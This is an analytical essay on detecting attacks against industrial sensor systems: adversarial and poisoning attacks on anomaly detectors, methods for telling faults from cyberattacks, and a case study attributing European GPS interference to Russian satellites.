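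An attacker can also try to cause false alarms. Tariq, Le and Woo (2022), in *Towards an Awareness of Time Series Anomaly Detection Models' Adversarial Vulnerability*, tested detectors for spacecraft and computer servers by changing each reading by at most a tenth of a standard deviation. Performance fell to as low as 0%. Small changes made one detector, which the Korean Aerospace Research Institute uses to monitor a satellite, flag an entire stretch of data as anomalous. An operator who receives alarms all day may well stop responding to them, which would help an attacker planning a real disturbance.

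### Detectors that keep learning

Pumps wear out and demand changes with the seasons, so a detector trained only once will raise more and more false alarms. Operators therefore often retrain detectors on recent readings. This lets an attacker poison the training data with false readings.

Suppose a detector has learned that a tank's level should be 2.00 m, and it flags any reading more than 3 cm from the learned level. Every night it moves the learned level one-thirtieth of the way towards that day's average reading. If an attacker keeps the reported level 3 cm above the learned one, the learned level rises by 0.1 cm a day. After 170 days it is 17 cm too high, so a reading 20 cm too high raises no alarm. Without the nightly updates, any reading more than 3 cm too high would have raised an alarm.

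The attack in this example is slow because every false reading has to pass the current detector. A second gauge that the attacker had not tampered with would reveal the attack long before the 170 days were over. The operator could also keep an old copy of the detector for comparison, but that copy would raise the same alarm if the tank's normal level had really changed by 17 cm.

Experiments with these detectors have produced mixed results. Kravchik (*Can't Boil This Frog*, 2020) tried to poison a neural network that retrains on data from one of the research water plants that Jia and colleagues used. The network resisted poisoning for all ten relevant attacks in the data set. Kravchik suggested that detectors monitoring physical processes may be more robust to poisoning than image classifiers or malware detectors. A plausible reason is that the network learns the relationships among many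 readings, so a false reading has to agree with the others while shifting what counts as normal.

Later that year, *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2020) presented two poisoning methods that worked on both artificial and real industrial data. The two results are compatible, because the failure of some attacks on one data set does not rule out better attacks. Operators should therefore not rely on retrained detectors to resist poisoning, although the earlier result suggests that poisoning them can be difficult.

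### Shuffling the noise

A more promising approach is to look for something an attack needs in order to work. *Noise, Why Can't You Bend?* (Shahriar, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents NoiFi, a detector that does this for WiFi sensing. A WiFi receiver can measure how a room weakens and delays each part of a signal, and a neural network can use these measurements to recognise gestures or other movements. An attacker who slightly alters the measurements might make the network mistake an ordinary gesture for a command to unlock a door.

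NoiFi uses the fact that chosen noise depends on its arrangement. If someone shuffled the attacker's changes to the panda photograph among the pixels, they would no longer match the classifier's weights and would mostly cancel out. Shuffling random noise makes no such difference, because it only produces more random noise. NoiFi checks for this in four steps:

1. A separate network estimates what the measurements would look like without noise. The difference between the estimate and the actual measurements is the estimated noise.
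2. The software makes several randomly shuffled copies of this noise.
3. It passes the original noise and the copies through the inner layers of the gesture classifier, which summarise each of them as 512 numbers.
4. It calculates the average distance between the summary of the original and those of the copies, and raises an alarm if this distance is too large.

Shahriar and colleagues measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen natural example. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Across two data sets and four kinds of attack, NoiFi's AUROC ranged from 0.93 to 1.00.

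A detector can have a high AUROC and still miss many attacks. In its weakest case, where the attacker knew the classifier, NoiFi had an AUROC of 0.96 but caught only 45% of attacks at a false-alarm rate below 1%. Shahriar and colleagues point out that this attack is weak and sometimes fails to change the label, but it succeeded 72% of the time. If the 45% and 72% figures describe the same attacks, at least 27% of the attacks changed the label and escaped detection.

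The main tests also favoured NoiFi because Shahriar and colleagues made the natural examples by shuffling the attackers' noise, the same operation the detector uses. They also tried Gaussian noise, isolated spikes and short bursts against one kind of attack, and the AUROC stayed at 0.979 or higher. This is better evidence, although these disturbances were all artificial. Real interference can have its own structure, as fog does in a photograph, and shuffling would destroy that structure just as it destroys the structure of an attacker's noise.

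The attackers in the main tests were not adaptive, but Shahriar and colleagues separately tested one who tried to change the label while keeping NoiFi's score low. The more weight this attacker put on hiding, the less often the attack changed the label, and the AUROC for successful attacks stayed close to 1. This result would be expected if attacks depend on the arrangement of their noise. The test was also more demanding than those most of the detectors in Tramèr's review had faced.

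However, the detector's own designers ran the test, and they used only one data set. The attacker worked with the added noise, while NoiFi scores the noise it estimates in its first step, so the test did not target errors in that estimate. Shahriar and colleagues left out slower attacks because WiFi measurements arrive continuously, but an attacker can prepare some manipulations in advance. For the adaptive attacks, they reported AUROC, which does not show how many attacks would escape detection at a low false-alarm rate.

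NoiFi's idea seems sound, and its results justify further work. But it is too early to rely on NoiFi against a determined attacker, because the detector that Carlini and Wagner found hardest to defeat also withstood one adaptive attack before failing against the next.

### What a convincing test contains

A test should begin with a threat model that states what the attacker knows and can change. The attack should then target everything between the sensor and the alarm, including any data-cleaning software and, if the detector retrains, its learning period. Carlini and Wagner recommend showing that strong attacks fail even when the attacker knows the detector completely. When such an attack fails, the testers should find out why, because they may only have chosen a poor goal for the attack's search.

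Designers should also publish their code so that others can attack their detectors. Carlini and Wagner had to rebuild seven of the ten detectors they tested because the code was not available.

Results should give the detection rate together with the false-alarm rate, because accuracy alone is a poor measure when attacks are rare. If 5% of the readings in a test come from attacks, a detector that never raises an alarm is 95% accurate. Carlini and Wagner suggest reporting at least the detection rate at a 1% false-alarm rate, which allows comparison between detectors. For a sensor that takes a reading every second, though, 1% means 864 false alarms a day, so an industrial test needs a much lower rate.

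The normal data should come from more than one source, and for sensors it should include real faults and rare events. Otherwise a detector may do well only because of a peculiarity of the data, such as the black frame around the digits, or because it flags everything unusual.

Tramèr's reduction is another check for classifiers. If a detector's results imply that a classifier far better than any known one is possible, the detector's designers should either explain the breakthrough or look for a stronger attack.

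Even a careful test covers only the attacks that someone tried, while a proof can cover every attack within the budget, though the proven figures are much lower. The detector with a guaranteed 37% on CIFAR-10 stays at or above that figure against any attacker within the budget, even one who knows how it works. That may be less impressive than catching 98% of a fixed list of attacks.

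## Telling a fault from an attack

After an alarm, the operator has to decide whether to send a repair crew or search the network for an intruder. The size of the residual doesn't help much, because faults and attacks can both produce large or small residuals. But a disturbance also affects some parts of the system more than others, and this pattern may differ between a broken component and a hijacked control.

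Researchers define "fault" differently. *Systemization of Knowledge* (2025), a survey of resilience in computer-controlled physical systems, counts any deviation in a sensor, actuator or software signal as a fault, even if an attacker causes it. Most researchers who work on telling faults from attacks use the word only for unintended failures.

### The direction of a disturbance

Roy and Dey, in *On Distinguishability of Anomalies as Physical Faults or Actuation Cyberattacks*, turn the question into one of geometry. They describe a system by

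rate of change of x = Ax + Bu + η

Here x is the state, and u is the command that the controller sends to actuators such as heaters, valves or motors. A describes how the system behaves if left alone, and B describes how commands affect it. The last term, η, is the unknown input, which covers every influence on the system that the rest of the equation leaves out. It is zero when nothing is wrong.

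An attacker who changes the command by α adds a push of Bα. A fault of size f adds a push of Ef, where E lists that fault's effect on each part of the state. Engineers can work out E from a failure mode and effects analysis, which identifies how each part of a system could fail and what would follow.

In Roy and Dey's example, B is (3, 2) and E is (2, 5). The numbers are abstract, but they could describe two rooms. One extra unit of heater command warms the first room by 3 degrees an hour and the second by 2. A leaking steam pipe warms the first room by 2 degrees an hour and the second by 5.

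The method has two steps:

1. Software runs a copy of the model with the same commands as the real system and keeps correcting the copy towards the measured temperatures. The corrections, once smoothed, give an estimate of η.
2. The software compares this estimate with the possible causes. Every attack lies on the line through (3, 2), and every fault lies on the line through (2, 5).

Roy and Dey call the comparison the distinguishability metric:

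M(η) = (distance from η to the nearest possible attack) − (distance from η to the nearest possible fault)

A positive score points to a fault and a negative one to an attack. At zero, the method cannot separate them. For the two rooms, the distances are

|3η₂ − 2η₁| / √13 and |5η₁ − 2η₂| / √29

A steam leak of size 1 gives η = (2, 5). This point is at distance 11/√13 ≈ 3.05 from the nearest attack and zero from the nearest fault, so it scores +3.05. Changing the heater command by one unit gives η = (3, 2), which scores −11/√29 ≈ −2.04.

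The scores are this large because the two lines are about 35 degrees apart. If they were only 5 degrees apart, the same leak would score about +0.47, and a small error in the estimate could change the answer.

Roy and Dey simulated one slowly growing fault and one attack, and the score had the correct sign in both cases once the estimate had settled. During the first 0.2 seconds of the fault, the score was zero or negative, so an immediate automatic response could have treated the fault as an attack. Two cases show that the method can work, but not how often. Their equations also leave out measurement noise. In the two-room example, an error of about 1.1 in the worst direction is enough to make the unit attack look like a fault. An operator should therefore treat any score near zero as undecided.

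### Three assumptions behind the score

Roy and Dey assume that a fault and an attack never happen together, that engineers know the fault directions, and that the sensors are honest. The table shows what the metric does when one of the first two assumptions is false:

| What happens | η | Distance to nearest attack | Distance to nearest fault | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam leak | (2, 5) | 3.05 | 0 | +3.05 | Fault |
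| Altered heater command | (3, 2) | 0 | 2.04 | −2.04 | Attack |
| Both at once | (5, 7) | 3.05 | 2.04 | +1.01 | Fault |
| A fault missing from the list, which warms only the first room | (2, 0) | 1.11 | 1.86 | −0.75 | Attack |

When a leak and an attack happen at the same time, the leak hides the attack. The verdict changes to "attack" only if the change in the command is about one and a half times the size of the leak.

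The fault in the last row fits neither known cause, because it has a length of 2 and lies more than 1 from either line. Subtracting one distance from the other hides this poor fit, so an operator would do better to look at the two distances separately and allow "neither" as an answer.

The method's most important requirement is a trustworthy reading of the whole state, here the temperature of both rooms. An attacker who alters the heater command and also falsifies the thermometer readings can make the software estimate any η, including that of a steam leak. Roy and Dey assume that such attacks do not occur. Their method also does not address an attacker who leaves the commands alone and only warms the air around a thermometer.

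### Attacks that imitate faults

Even with honest sensors, an attacker might choose commands that have the same effect as a fault. Roy and Dey call this a fault-mimicking attack. According to their condition, an attack is indistinguishable from a fault of size f if

α = B†Ef

where B† is the pseudo-inverse of B. The pseudo-inverse gives the command whose effect comes closest to that of the fault.

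However, even the command whose effect is closest to a fault's may not imitate the fault well. For a steam leak of size 1, the formula gives α = 16/13, or about 1.23. That command warms the rooms by 3.69 and 2.46 degrees an hour, while the leak warms them by 2 and 5. The command's score is −2.51, which clearly indicates an attack. The example contradicts the condition as written, which would mean that an attacker could imitate every fault, since there is always some closest command.

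The correct condition follows from Roy and Dey's own criterion, under which an attack that perfectly imitates a fault must score zero. Any attack is at distance zero from the nearest attack, so a perfect imitation must also be at distance zero from the nearest fault. The attacker's commands must therefore be able to produce the fault's direction. In the two-room example they can't, because the heater always warms the first room more than the second.

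The push (2, 5) becomes possible if the attacker also controls a heater that warms only the second room. Two thirds of a unit from the first heater and 3.67 units from the second add up to (2, 5). With both heaters, the attacker can produce any push. The distance to the nearest attack is then always zero, so the score is never positive and the method can never identify a fault.

Even with only one heater, a fault in the actuator itself can look like an attack. A heater stuck at too high a setting pushes the room temperatures in the direction (3, 2), exactly as an altered command does, so measuring those temperatures cannot distinguish the two causes, however accurate the thermometers are. The geometric method is therefore best suited to faults that affect a system in ways its own controls cannot.

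### How likely an attack is

When a fault and an attack can leave the same pattern, the operator can still judge which is more probable from how common each cause is and how well it explains the pattern.

Suppose faults are 60 times as common as attacks, and a certain pattern of readings is 20 times as likely in an attack as in a fault. Out of 6,100 alarms, 6,000 come from faults and 100 from attacks. If the pattern appears in 1% of the faults and 20% of the attacks, it appears in 60 faults and 20 attacks. The chance that an alarm with this pattern comes from an attack is

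20 / (20 + 60) = 25%

So although the pattern is strong evidence of an attack, a fault is still three times as likely as an attack. The pattern would have to be 1,140 times as likely in an attack as in a fault to raise the chance of an attack to 95%.

Ahmed and colleagues suggest several cues that could shift these odds. They expect faults to be abrupt and random, and attacks to be carefully planned and last long enough to do substantial damage. A fault usually starts in one device, while an attacker may need to alter several at once. Cause and effect may also help, because a failed valve at a tank's inlet changes the reading of the flow meter behind it, but a failed flow meter has no effect on the valve. Someone who falsifies the flow therefore has to falsify the valve's reported position too.

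Ahmed and colleagues did not test these proposals, and exceptions are easy to find. Without any attacker, a seized fan makes a thermometer drift slowly, and a power surge can disturb many devices at once. The suspected manipulation in Paris was over quickly.

A more serious problem with the calculation is that attackers can adapt to it. If they copy a common fault so well that its pattern is equally likely under both causes, the calculated chance of an attack falls to 1 in 61, or 1.6%. Better imitations therefore make the operator more confident that only a repair crew is needed.

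Attackers can also choose when to attack. Suppose storms make faults ten times as common. An operator who assumes that attacks are spread evenly over the year will expect 600 faults for every attack during a storm, so the telltale pattern implies only a 3% chance of an attack. But if storms cover 5% of the year and attackers always wait for one, attacks during storms are 20 times as common as the operator believes. The true ratio is then 30 faults to one attack, and the same pattern implies a 40% chance of an attack.

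Maintenance records can show how often pumps fail in bad weather, but no comparable record shows how often attackers will strike next year or what they will imitate. The 25% therefore depends on a guess about their behaviour. Adding information that the attacker would find hard to control is a more reliable way to improve the odds of telling a fault from an attack.

### Checking both ends of the data link

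In a controlled plant, sensors send readings to the controller, which sends commands back. *Dual Detection Framework for Faults and Integrity Attacks in Cyber-Physical Control Systems* (Xue, Shen and colleagues, 2025) places a detector at each end.

The controller-side detector, which is the usual kind, predicts the readings from the commands that the controller sent and compares its predictions with the readings that arrived. The plant-side detector runs a copy of the controller to predict the commands from the readings that left the plant, then compares its predictions with the commands that arrived.

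A fault in the plant changes the readings, which sets off the controller-side detector. The plant-side detector does not go off, because the controller still responds to those readings as designed. In a covert attack, someone alters the commands and subtracts the effects from the readings before they reach the controller. This keeps the controller-side detector from going off, but the plant-side detector does, because the commands that reach the plant do not follow from the readings that left it.

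Xue and colleagues simulated these cases with a model of a drone:

| What happens | Controller-side alarm | Plant-side alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | Yes | No |
| Covert attack | No | Yes |
| Fault and covert attack | Yes | Yes |
| Replay of old readings, with or without a fault | No | Yes |

The last row shows a gap in the method. If a fault occurs while an attacker is replaying old readings, it leaves no trace on the controller side, so the operator learns of the attack but not the fault.

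Using the two detectors together makes it much harder for an attacker to stay hidden. Xue and colleagues proved that, without noise, no attack that simply adds numbers to the commands and readings can get past both detectors. With noise, small changes can still pass. The plant-side detector also needs the operator's target for the plant, so Xue and colleagues restrict the method to plants whose target is fixed or follows a set pattern.

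Their rule works for stealthy attacks but can mislabel clumsy ones. If an attacker simply adds five degrees to the readings on the link, the altered readings do not fit the commands, and the commands do not fit the true readings. Both detectors should respond, so the operator would look for a fault that does not exist.

The two detectors separate disturbances by where they enter, regardless of intent. If someone holds a heat source next to a thermometer, the false reading leaves the plant like any other and the controller responds normally, so the rule classifies this manipulation as a fault. But a defective cable that accidentally corrupts commands would count as an attack.

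In *Cyber Attack and Machine Induced Fault Detection and Isolation Methodologies*, Taheri, Khorasani and colleagues also monitor both ends, but they send estimates from one end to the other and calculate four residuals. Each responds to a single cause: an attack on the actuators, an attack on the sensor data, an actuator fault or a sensor fault. In one simulation, a covert attack ran from the start, an actuator fault followed after five seconds and a sensor fault after ten. The residuals identified all three. The method therefore doesn't need Roy and Dey's assumption that a fault and an attack never coincide.

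The design by Taheri and colleagues depends on a different assumption, that the attacker may know every detail of the detectors but cannot reach all the channels that connect the two ends. The design also has to meet several mathematical conditions. When they deliberately broke one, an attacker could remove every trace of an actuator attack from the residual meant to reveal it. They also tested an earlier method that varies the commands in a regular pattern to expose hidden attacks, and an ordinary actuator fault set it off.

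### Measurement errors and changes in the process

Other methods use knowledge of what causes what. *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* (Suhr, Kaltenpoth and Vreeken, 2026) separates measurement anomalies, in which an instrument wrongly records a process that is running normally, from mechanistic anomalies, in which the process itself has changed.

Downstream measurements can distinguish a physical fault from a false reading. Suppose a pump's speed determines the flow through a pipe, and the flow determines how fast a tank fills. If the flow meter gives a false reading, the tank still fills at the usual rate, so the recorded flow matches neither the pump speed nor the tank's fill rate. If the pipe leaks before the meter, less water reaches both the meter and the tank, so the recorded flow is too low for the pump speed but matches the tank's fill rate.

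| What happens | Flow fits the pump speed | Filling rate fits the flow |
|---|---|---|
| The flow meter is wrong | No | No |
| The pipe leaks before the meter | No | Yes |
| Someone falsifies the flow and the tank level to match each other | No | Yes |

Suhr and colleagues' software, CALI, favors the explanation with the fewest separate failures. A flow meter error would explain both mismatches in the first row, whereas a change in the process would require the pump and the tank to go wrong together. This preference is sensible for accidents, but an attacker with access to two sensors can exploit it, because the coordinated false readings in the last row look like a single real leak. Suhr and colleagues do not model an attacker.

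CALI was tested on measurements from a physical test rig, with anomalies of known origin inserted. When given the correct diagram of causes and effects, it found 90% of the true causes of medium-sized anomalies. It did less well when other software had to learn the diagram from the data. On a second dataset with weaker anomalies, every method tested found few of the causes.

The method has two limits that more data cannot remove. If nothing lies downstream of a quantity, a false reading and a real change leave the same record. In the example, the tank level is last in the chain, so the method cannot tell a wrong level gauge from a tank that is filling too slowly. The method also assumes that a recorded value has no effect on the process, but control systems constantly violate this assumption. If a thermostat acts on a falsely high temperature, for example, the room becomes colder.

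Suhr and colleagues also ran CALI on 5,000 New York taxi trips, and the results show that its two categories, measurement errors and changes in the process, do not separate accident from intent. CALI classed a record of 9.4 miles in 12 seconds as a measurement error, which is surely right, since the taxi would have been travelling at more than three times the speed of sound. It classed two trips with a $52 fare as changes in the process, and these turned out to be journeys at the fixed price for Kennedy airport. It put a trip of zero miles with a $220 fare in the same category, though Suhr and colleagues suspect possible fraud in that case. CALI was right to give the pricing rule and the possible fraud the same label, because both changed how the fare arose.

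### Locating the sensors that no longer fit

An operator who doesn't yet know whether a fault or an attack caused an anomaly may still be able to identify the affected sensor. Kulinski, Bagchi and Inouye (2020), in *Feature Shift Detection*, consider an attacker who takes over a sensor and replays its readings from an earlier day. Each reading is ordinary for that sensor, but the replayed readings no longer rise and fall with those of the neighbouring sensors. Kulinski and colleagues therefore test whether each sensor still has its usual relationship to all the others.

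The simulation had 25 sensors, and the attacker might control one of them. The table shows how the results depend on mutual information, which measures how much the other sensors reveal about the one under attack and is zero if they reveal nothing.

| Mutual information | Share of attacks detected and correctly located | Share of accusations that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 96% | 93% |
| 0.1 | 86% | 92% |
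| 0.05 | 55% | 87% |
| 0.01 | 13% | 61% |

A test that examined each sensor separately located none of these attacks. But even the better test depends on sensors that overlap in what they measure.

Natural changes in real data also made attacks harder to identify. Kulinski and colleagues simulated attacks on records of household energy use. When they shuffled the records to remove the effect of time, the test detected 96% of the attacks. In the original order, household conditions changed naturally from one period to the next, and the test raised an alarm every time at its usual threshold. With a threshold that allowed for natural change, it detected only 9% of the attacks. A more flexible statistical model raised this to 63% but identified the attacked sensor in less than 4% of cases. Kulinski and colleagues conclude that separating harmless from hostile changes is "difficult (if not impossible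 in certain cases)" without further assumptions.

Locating a problem is easier when it affects a large group of sensors. In *Detection of Cyber-Physical Faults and Intrusions from Physical Correlations* (2016), Lokhov, Lemons and colleagues analysed 974 data streams from an office building's air conditioning. One fan was oscillating because its control loops were working against each other. The effect on any single room was too small to stand out, but the 209 streams connected to the fan shared a slight rhythm. The software picked out the 30 streams that moved together most strongly, and with suitable settings all 30 were connected to that fan.

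Small groups are much harder to find. Lokhov and colleagues imitated an intruder by raising the temperature settings of ten air outlets by half a degree Fahrenheit and later lowering them. This left a clear common pattern in only 16 streams. The software reliably identified the whole group among up to about 256 (16²) streams, but began to fail when there were more.

Lokhov and colleagues used the same analysis for the faulty fan and the imitated intrusion. This helps an engineer decide which equipment to inspect, but the analysis would identify the same fan whether its control loops were badly tuned or someone had tampered with them.

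### Adding records from the network

All of these methods use physical readings and commands, but an attacker who came through the network may also have left traces there, such as an unfamiliar login or a changed program. *Differentiation Between Faults and Cyberattacks through Combined Analysis of Cyberspace Logs* (2026) argues that physical measurements alone are not enough to distinguish faults from attacks accurately. It proposes a method for distributed energy systems, such as groups of solar panels and batteries. The software traces how physical quantities pass through the control programs, then uses engineers' knowledge of the equipment to connect computer log entries with events in the measurements.

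The earlier calculation shows how much such a record could add. Suppose the operator puts the chance of an attack at 25%, or odds of one to three. A log then shows that an unknown account changed the controller's settings just before the alarm. If such a log entry is 30 times as likely in an attack as in a fault, the odds become ten to one, and the chance of an attack rises to 91%.

Multiplying the odds like this is valid only if the log and the readings are independent once the cause is known. They may not be, because a technician who notices a fault may log in from home to correct it, and the fault then produces a suspicious entry. A login after the readings went wrong is therefore much weaker evidence of an attack than one before. An attacker may also delete entries, so a clean log should lower the estimated odds of an attack only a little.

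### Whether the distinction is worth its cost

The operator has to act before the cause is certain. Let p be the chance of an attack, C the cost of stopping the plant needlessly and D the extra damage if an attack continues. If the only choice is between stopping and carrying on, stopping is worthwhile when

pD > (1 − p)C

If the chance of an attack is 25%, stopping the plant is justified only when the damage would be more than three times the cost of stopping, and at 1.6% the damage would have to be more than 60 times that cost. A method that moves the estimated chance from one figure to the other can therefore reverse the decision at many plants, but not where the damage would be very small or catastrophic.

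The people Ahmed and colleagues interviewed generally thought the distinction useful. One saw "no need to shut the whole system under assumption of attack" if the cause might be a fault. Another expected that recognizing faults quickly would shorten investigations and let staff respond to real attacks sooner. The five of the 19 interviewees who worked on responding to attacks expected the distinction to save time by narrowing the search.

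Faults are frequent in such plants, so needless shutdowns could become common, and Ahmed and colleagues also warn of panic among staff. But they do not quantify these losses, and they did not ask interviewees what a plant would pay for a better diagnosis or how many errors it would accept. The interviews are reasonable evidence that people want such a tool, but they cannot show that it would pay for itself.

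One participant also warned that staff who decide an incident was not an attack may skip the forensic work and develop no protection against a repeat. An operator can limit this risk with little effort by saving the logs and setting aside the suspect part whatever the first diagnosis, since a repair can destroy evidence that the diagnosis was wrong.

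## Establishing human cause and intent

Saved logs and suspect parts only help if someone can work out what they show. An investigator who suspects foul play has three questions to answer:

1. Are the readings anomalous?
2. Did people cause the anomaly?
3. Did those people mean to do harm?

Showing that a person caused an anomaly doesn't show that anyone intended it. If a welder working beside a thermometer raises its reading by five degrees, the anomaly has a human cause but still counts as natural, because nobody intended the false reading. An investigation into satellite navigation, published in 2026, shows how far sensor data can help establish human cause and intent.

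### Short drops in the signal

The American, European and Chinese satellite navigation systems (GPS, Galileo and BeiDou) all work by radio. Most of their satellites are about 20,000 km up, and their signals are so weak at the ground that another transmitter on a nearby frequency can drown them out. Authenticated signals, whose sender the receiver can verify, are just as easy to drown out. Reference stations at fixed points around the world record these signals, in many cases every second, including how strong each one is compared with the background noise. This ratio is measured in decibels (dB). A fall of 3 dB halves it, and a fall of 10 dB cuts it to a tenth.

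In late 2024, a researcher in Britain noticed occasions when the ratio dropped for less than ten seconds at stations across much of northern Europe. He told Dana Goward, head of the Resilient Navigation and Timing Foundation (RNTF), which campaigns for backups to GPS. Goward describes this in an opinion piece, RNTF's *Russia is jamming GPS from space* (2026). The foundation passed the tip to other researchers, including Todd Humphreys at the University of Texas. Clements, Kriezis and Humphreys then analysed the records of 165 stations from January 2019 to early May 2026 in *Chasing Lightning* (2026).

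They tested each station separately. For every navigation signal that the station is tracking, the software compares the current ratio with the ratios a few seconds earlier and later:

dip = ½ × (earlier value − 2 × current value + later value)

If the three values are 45, 39 and 45 dB, the dip is 6 dB. If they are 45, 42 and 39 dB, the dip is zero, so the test detects brief drops but not steady declines. The software averages the dips over all the signals and raises an alarm if the average exceeds a threshold. Clements and colleagues set each station's threshold from its own past data, at a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000.

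At one test a second, that still means eight or nine false alarms per station per day. An alarm at a single station therefore rules out very few causes. It could come from noise, a faulty antenna or a jammer in a passing van.

### From one station to a continent

Twenty-one stations triggered alarms together on 9 June 2021, and 58 did so about five minutes later. In the second event, stations in Finland, Italy and Greenland all recorded a drop that lasted about three seconds. The largest drop at any station was 6 dB.

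If false alarms at the 165 stations were independent, two stations would go off in the same second about every two hours, three about every 16 days and five about every 3,400 years, so coincidence can't explain 58. This conclusion doesn't depend on the threshold being exactly right. Even a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100 would produce fewer than two alarms a second on average.

So a common cause affected the stations, but it could still have been a fault in a navigation satellite. Clements and colleagues found that every GPS signal on L1, the main frequency, weakened at the same moment, and that Galileo and BeiDou signals centred on the same frequency weakened by similar amounts. This rules out a fault in one satellite's own signal, but not a satellite leaking interference onto the others' signals.

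The affected area is too large for a source on or near the ground. In The Insider's *Scientists name Russian early-warning satellites as a source of GPS interference*, Humphreys said that a jammer on the ground affects a radius of no more than about 50 km, and one on an aircraft up to about 450 km. Radio waves at these frequencies travel in nearly straight lines, so a single source has to be above the horizon at every station it disturbs. Clements and colleagues calculated that a source disturbing all 58 stations would have to be at least 1,212 km high.

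That left 201 catalogued satellites in the right part of the sky. Stations that recorded nothing could not shorten the list, because a satellite's narrow beam can miss a station that has a clear view of the satellite.

### Ruling out the Sun

The Sun is also above the horizon for half the world at once, and it sometimes drowns navigation signals without anybody's help. A solar radio burst is a sudden surge of radio noise from the Sun. Clements and colleagues compared the short drops with a burst that accompanied a strong solar flare on 11 November 2025:

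| | Short drops over Europe | Solar radio burst |
|---|---|---|
| **Duration** | Less than 10 seconds in most cases | Hundreds of seconds |
| **Onset** | Within a second | Slower |
| **Frequencies** | L1 and sometimes a nearby BeiDou frequency, but neither of the other two GPS frequencies | All three GPS frequencies |
| **Area** | Europe, Greenland and Canada | The sunlit side of the Earth |
| **Largest drop reported** | 10 dB, in Poland | 17 dB, in South Africa |

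The natural event produced the larger drop, so an investigator judging by size alone would have suspected the wrong one. The other rows rule out the Sun as the cause of the short drops. Spectra from a monitoring receiver in Poland support this. In each of 48 strong events recorded in 2024 and 2025, the interference had the same shape, a peak about 5 MHz wide at 1577.5 MHz, about 2 MHz above L1 (1575.42 MHz). Noise from the Sun covers a far wider range of frequencies.

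### The working week

Clements and colleagues found 75 days with at least one strong event (a drop of 5 dB or more at any station). The first was in October 2019. Another 47 days had only weaker events.

The strong events occurred mostly during business hours on business days, in Universal Time. A 40-hour working week covers 24% of all hours, so a source unrelated to the working week would produce only about a quarter of its bursts in those hours.

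The weekly pattern is strong evidence of a human cause, and better evidence than the hour of the day. The Sun and the upper atmosphere follow a daily cycle, and a satellite's orbit may bring it over Europe at particular hours, but no natural source of radio noise stops on weekends.

Interference that occurs only during working hours could still be accidental, because a factory machine that leaks radio noise also does so only when staff are at work. The timing within each day is also inconclusive. Large bursts often came at multiples of 150 seconds, which suggests a timer, but equipment can run on a timer and cause interference nearby without anyone noticing.

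### Finding the satellite

Signal strength alone could not identify the source because nobody knew how powerful the transmitter was or where it was pointing, so Clements and colleagues needed recordings of the interference itself. On 11 February 2026, receivers in Amsterdam and Trondheim captured the same 2.3 seconds of one burst.

A radio signal travels about 300 metres in a microsecond. If a burst reaches Trondheim one microsecond later than Amsterdam, its source is about 300 metres farther from Trondheim than from Amsterdam. A single time difference fits a curved surface of possible positions. But a satellite moves quickly and the difference changes with it, so a series of measurements contains much more information than one.

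The researchers measured the difference 40 times over two seconds. They checked the method on the GPS satellites in the recordings, whose positions they knew, and the results were correct to within 15 billionths of a second, or about 4.5 metres.

They then took every catalogued satellite that was above the horizon at all the affected stations and calculated the arrival-time differences it would have produced. They compared these with the readings, as in a residual test, but with a separate measurement model for each satellite. The threshold gave the true source only a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. One satellite passed, Cosmos 2546, which belongs to a Russian system called EKS that watches for missile launches. After a constant correction of 188 metres for the error in its catalogued orbit, the residuals had a standard deviation of 1.2 metres.

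When the researchers searched the entire catalogue, a Starlink satellite also fitted the arrival times. But it was over the Pacific, below the horizon at all the stations, so it couldn't have caused the drops. Two seconds of data from two receivers would not have been enough without the rest of the network.

The identification assumes that the source is in the public catalogue and that no relevant satellite had made a large manoeuvre. The catalogued position of Cosmos 2546 was 40 hours old, and the researchers allowed for errors of 10 km. A second satellite would have matched only if they had allowed for errors of 500 km. The evidence for this one burst is about as good as remote measurements can provide.

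The evidence is less direct for the other events. The recorded burst was in the BeiDou band, and Clements and colleagues link it to bursts near L1 by their similar timing and geographical pattern. Cosmos 2546 went into orbit only in May 2020, too late for the events of 2019. On all 75 days, however, at least one EKS satellite was more than 35 degrees above the horizon at every affected station. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a missile-warning system needs to keep satellites high over the northern hemisphere much of the time anyway.

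Engineers at GMV, a Spanish technology company, independently traced the interference to at least two of the satellites. According to The Insider, the two teams' work reliably identifies the source in three cases, while the other events have the same type of signal but too little data. It would be surprising if a different source had produced the rest, given the matching spectra, but nobody has located the source of each burst.

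Identifying the satellite behind a signal doesn't prove intent, because satellites can malfunction. Clements and colleagues mention two GPS satellites and a BeiDou satellite that had earlier leaked interference, apparently because of faulty or badly configured hardware. The BeiDou satellite transmitted its stray tones continuously, whereas the Russian bursts stop after a few seconds and occur only during the working week. The bursts also sometimes switch from the GPS band to the BeiDou band, but never use both at once. It would be very strange for a fault to do all this for seven years, so it is reasonable to conclude that people scheduled or commanded the transmissions.

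### The dispute over intent

In their paper, Clements and colleagues write that the interference would be a serious escalation "if deliberate", but they do not claim that anyone meant to disrupt navigation. Ars Technica's *Tests suggest Russian satellites can jam GPS on a continental scale* (2026) also describes the intent as uncertain.

Humphreys has gone further in interviews. The Ars Technica article, as copied on SoylentNews, quotes him telling the YouTube science channel Veritasium, "I can no longer say this is accidental with confidence." He speculated that Russia was testing a jammer slightly to one side of the GPS frequency and could retune it in a war. Goward quotes him making the stronger claim that the data show the interference "has to be intentional".

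Richard Bowden, who heads the navigation division at GMV, agrees that the signals are intentional. But he wrote that his team "can't be sure they are intentionally malicious", and he has suggested that the bursts might be short messages from the satellites.

Part of this disagreement is about the word "intentional", since someone can intend to transmit without intending to disturb anybody's receiver. Goward's reasons include the weekday pattern, short duration and high power, all of which a scheduled radio message could have. He also lists irregular spacing as a sign that the equipment isn't malfunctioning, although Clements and colleagues describe the bursts within a day as typically periodic. His reasons are good evidence of an intended transmission, but most of them give little indication of its purpose.

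The choice of frequencies is better evidence for jamming. The bursts are next to the frequencies of two foreign navigation systems, and The Insider reports that they leave GLONASS, Russia's own system, unaffected. An engineer looking for a message channel would also avoid GLONASS, but would have had many other frequencies to choose from. The peak is 2 MHz from the centre of the GPS band, however, which counts against jamming. Goward interprets the offset as an attempt to test the jammer unnoticed. He may be right, but he would presumably have counted a peak at the centre as evidence of jamming too, so the offset can't add much to his case.

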